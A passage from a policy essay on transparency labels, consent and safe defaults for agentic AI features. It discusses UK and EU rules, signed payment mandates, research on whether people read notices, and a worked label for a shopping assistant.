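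The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, announced a separate arrangement in its *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026). Meta has committed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme, which will let the ICO examine the technology, people's experience of it and their feedback as Muse develops. This could uncover problems that individual users never notice, but the statement gives no timetable for the reports and does not say whether the public will see them. Because the scheme is voluntary, its value depends on how much Meta discloses and on whether the ICO is willing to use its legal powers if it finds a breach.

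Before the launch, the ICO told Meta that both users "and the wider public" must be able to understand and control how Muse uses their personal data. The wider public includes people like Usman, who thought he was messaging Matt Robb. Meta would probably need to put a label in the Marketplace chat to give Usman that understanding.

The FCA published its own expectations on the same day in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which is addressed to technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. O'Hanlon (2026) reports in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* that the regulator believes agents need clear limits to protect consumers.

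The CMA and ICO also jointly advised consumers to find out what an agent can do without asking them, and whether a permission covers one task or continues. They suggested starting with the most limited mode. This is good advice for someone setting up Muse, and it might have helped Robb. It doesn't help people who don't know they have an agent, though they most need a limited mode.

### Identities that machines can check

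A shop may want to know who sent an agent to its website, and the answer affects whether the agent can shop there. According to The Register, as cited by KBY Technologies, Amazon has blocked shopping agents from its main site, Walmart lets them in through its own gateway, and United Airlines has banned transactions by unauthorised AI bots.

Most technical proposals use digital signatures. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, is one example. The user approves an instruction or a shopping basket, and software turns the approval into a signed record called a mandate. The agent presents the mandate when it pays, and the shop and the payment company can check that the mandate is unaltered and matches the purchase. No law requires companies to adopt the protocol.

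A mandate could settle some of the disputes about whether Tom's $480 printer purchase was authorized. If the shopping app had been required to present a mandate and had none, the seller could have refused the order. But the app's provider might then be tempted to create a mandate automatically whenever Tom typed a request. The seller would have good reason to trust the valid signature, but Tom would still not know he had bought anything.

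Much therefore depends on where the mandate is signed. If the provider's server can sign for Tom, the mandate proves only that the provider treated his words as an order. If Tom must sign with his fingerprint on his own phone, on a screen that shows the item and its price, an agent added by an update can hardly buy a printer without his noticing. That screen protects him more than the identity does, because it works as a confirmation prompt.

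### The rules side by side

| Rule or proposal | Main duty or idea | On whom | Whom it informs | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Make clear that people are interacting with AI | Providers of AI systems | Anyone who interacts with the AI | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| EU Digital Fairness Act | Would restrict manipulative design | Businesses selling to consumers | Possibly users | Planned, not law |
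| Singapore's framework | Explain what the agent can do, and require approval at important points | Organisations using agents | Mainly users | Voluntary |
| California's bot law | Do not mislead people about a bot in order to sell or win votes | Whoever uses the bot | Third parties | In force since 2019 |
| Maine's chatbot law | Tell consumers who might think they are dealing with a human | Businesses | Third parties | In force since 2025 |
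| Warner's draft bill | Act loyally towards the user | Providers of agents | Mainly regulators, through a registry | Discussion draft |
| CMA guidance | Tell customers about an agent if it might affect their decisions | Businesses using agents | Mainly third parties | Guidance on existing law |
| ICO call for evidence | Asks how organisations handle transparency, logs and identities | Developers and users of agents | Potentially all three kinds of reader | Closed, and will feed into a statutory code |
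| Google's payments protocol | Attach a signed record of approval to a purchase | Companies that adopt it | Shops and payment systems | Voluntary |

The three notice rules that already bind companies, from the EU, California and Maine, are about making clear to people that they are dealing with AI. Under Singapore's voluntary framework, organisations should explain what an agent can do for its user. General consumer and data protection law also applies to these features but does not specify a label for them.

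### Do people read labels?

No published study appears to have tested a label for an agentic feature that is on by default. Research on older notices suggests that a label's effect depends heavily on where it appears and what people can do after seeing it.

Android's early permission screens are a close comparison to labels on agents, because they told people what an app could do before they installed it. For *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 users online and observed 25 in a laboratory. Only 17% paid attention to the permissions during installation. In the online survey, 3% correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant. People had already decided to install the app when they reached the screen, and they could only accept all the permissions or cancel the installation.

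Labels can help more when people see them while choosing a product. In *Privacy as Part of the App Decision-Making Process*, Kelley, Cranor and Sadeh (2013) put a short list of "privacy facts" on the page where people compared apps. In tests with 20 people in a laboratory and 366 online, they found that the list could lead people to choose apps that requested fewer permissions. This is encouraging for labels on new agents. But someone whose mail program has gained an agent in an update isn't comparing products, and moving years of email elsewhere would be a lot of work.

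Apple introduced privacy labels in its App Store in December 2020. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2022) interviewed 24 iPhone users for *How Usable Are iOS App Privacy Labels?* and found that many misunderstood the terms and the layout. The labels were also separate from the settings that control an app's access, so users who disliked what they read had no obvious next step. An agent label could avoid this separation by putting the agent's off switch beside the text.

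*Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment with 40 people in which removing the "reject all" button from the first screen of a cookie notice raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. It made no difference whether the notice was a banner or blocked the whole page. A company could therefore label an agentic feature honestly and still get more people to accept it by hiding the option to decline.

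Other warnings work rather well. Akhawe and Felt (2013) analysed more than 25 million browser warnings for *Alice in Warningland*. People ignored about a quarter of Chrome's warnings about malicious websites and a tenth of Firefox's. They ignored 70% of Chrome's warnings about a site's security certificate, compared with a third of Firefox's. The two browsers had different users as well as different designs, so design may not explain the whole gap. Still, the results show that people don't always click through. Most stopped when the warning was rare and concerned an obvious danger.

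The best-known experiment on disclosing AI tested disclosure to the people an AI contacts, rather than to its users. Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial company to sales calls from human workers or a chatbot. When customers did not know they were talking to a chatbot, it sold as well as experienced staff. Telling them at the start of the call cut purchases by almost 80%.

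The CMA's test is whether knowing about the AI might affect people's decisions. This experiment is a very clear example, because customers rejected a chatbot that was good at its job, though businesses may take that as a reason to avoid labels. The experiment also shows that people react to a short spoken sentence, at least when it comes first. It doesn't show whether they would understand a longer one about what an agent may do with their card.

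### A label for a shopping assistant

Suppose the provider of Tom's shopping app had wanted to tell him about the update. A first attempt might read:

> Your assistant can now buy things. It orders from any seller in this app and pays with your card ending 4417. It asks you before placing an order over $50.

The label has 32 words and avoids vague terms such as "sensitive". If it appears above the search box before Tom's first request, it makes him aware that an agent is present. The word "buy" makes him aware that the agent can act. The label also describes the agent's scope by naming the sellers, the card and a limit.

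The limit is weaker than it looks. The assistant could place ten orders of $49 each and spend $490 without asking. The label also leaves out that each seller will receive Tom's name and address. A second version deals with both problems:

> Your assistant can now buy things. It orders from any seller in this app, gives the seller your name and address, and pays with your card ending 4417. It can spend up to $50 a month without asking.

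This takes nine seconds to read at 240 words a minute. With this limit, "printer under $500" would have prompted a question, because the printer cost $480.

Even with the label, if Tom types "phone charger under $20", he cannot tell whether he will get a list of chargers or an order for one. Another sentence on the label could explain which words count as an order, but few people would remember it a month later. A separate "Buy for me" button would work better, because he would choose between looking and buying each time, and the label would need to cover much less.

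A label shown once informs one person. After Tom dismisses it, his daughter may use the same tablet the next day without seeing it. Amazon's Alexa+ has a similar problem with guests in a living room. A company would have to show the label to each new user or keep a short version on the screen.

A company could test the label by asking users who have and haven't seen it what they expect to happen when they type "phone charger under $20". If both groups give similar answers, the label isn't working.

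### What supporters and critics say

One argument for labels is fairness, since people can't refuse something they have never heard of. Adding a sentence costs the company almost nothing. A label also gives regulators something to enforce. If a company says its assistant will spend no more than $50 a month and it spends $60, the company has made a false statement, which is much easier to prove than unfair design. Journalists and researchers can check the claim too.

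Critics worry that users would see too many labels. Someone with 12 apps that each announce a new ability every month would see 144 labels a year, and would probably soon stop reading them. If companies used labels only when a feature gained the ability to do something irreversible or visible to other people, each app might need two a year. The user would then see 24, which is still a lot, but each would describe something they might want to refuse. The browser warnings suggest that people keep reading labels if they are rare and serious.

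Another worry is that labels would delay useful features, because companies improve agents constantly and lawyers might have to approve a new label for every small change. The same restriction would answer most of this objection. An assistant would need a new label if it started buying printers, but not if it only got better at finding them. A single nine-second delay is worth it when an assistant starts making purchases.

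The harder criticism is that labels shift responsibility to the user. A company that has shown a label can argue that the user is to blame for whatever happens next, as critics said of Microsoft's warning about Copilot Actions. The Android study makes this argument look weak, since most people didn't pay attention to a list shown during installation. A regulator that accepted a label as a complete defence would be relying on users to pay attention to it.

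### What works when nobody reads the label

The alternatives to labels differ mainly in what happens to people who ignore the labels. Suppose an app with 100,000 users adds automatic buying, and 17% of them read the label, the same share who paid attention to permissions on Android. If buying is on by default, the other 83,000 have an assistant that can spend their money, and they have not read about it. If buying is off until users turn it on, those people keep getting lists.

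Some of those 83,000 would have liked the assistant to buy things for them, and they go without that convenience until they hear about it from a friend or find the setting. That loss is real, but they can fix it in a minute, whereas returning an unwanted printer would cost Tom $97. The comparison favours opt-in for irreversible actions. The case for opt-in is much less clear for Copilot's edits in Word, which the user can see and undo.

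If a feature is opt-in, a company can help fewer people miss out on it by asking at the right moment. When someone first types "printer under $500" after the update, the app could offer "Just show me" and "Buy it for me" as buttons of the same size, so that everyone who uses the feature sees the choice. Some would still press whichever button was nearer, as they do with cookie banners, so the app should show the item and the price before it pays.

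Requiring users to approve each purchase lets them catch that mistake, as well as later ones caused by the agent misunderstanding a request. This works without a label. But a law that required approval for every action would probably fail, because users would tire of the prompts and approve them without checking. A law could instead require approval only for a short, fixed list of actions.

Safe defaults need the least attention from users. A rule could require companies to start every agent in its most limited mode, and to return an existing feature to that mode when an update lets it take a new kind of action. If the rule applied to all companies, none would lose customers to a rival for following it. That would address the objection they would raise that a cautious default makes their agent look worse than a competitor's.

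Making the provider liable lets it choose between a label, a prompt and a separate button, and gives it a reason to check whether users understand its label. But liability does little about harms that are hard to price, such as a message that embarrasses someone in front of two colleagues. Those harms still call for a prompt or a default that keeps the agent from sending messages.
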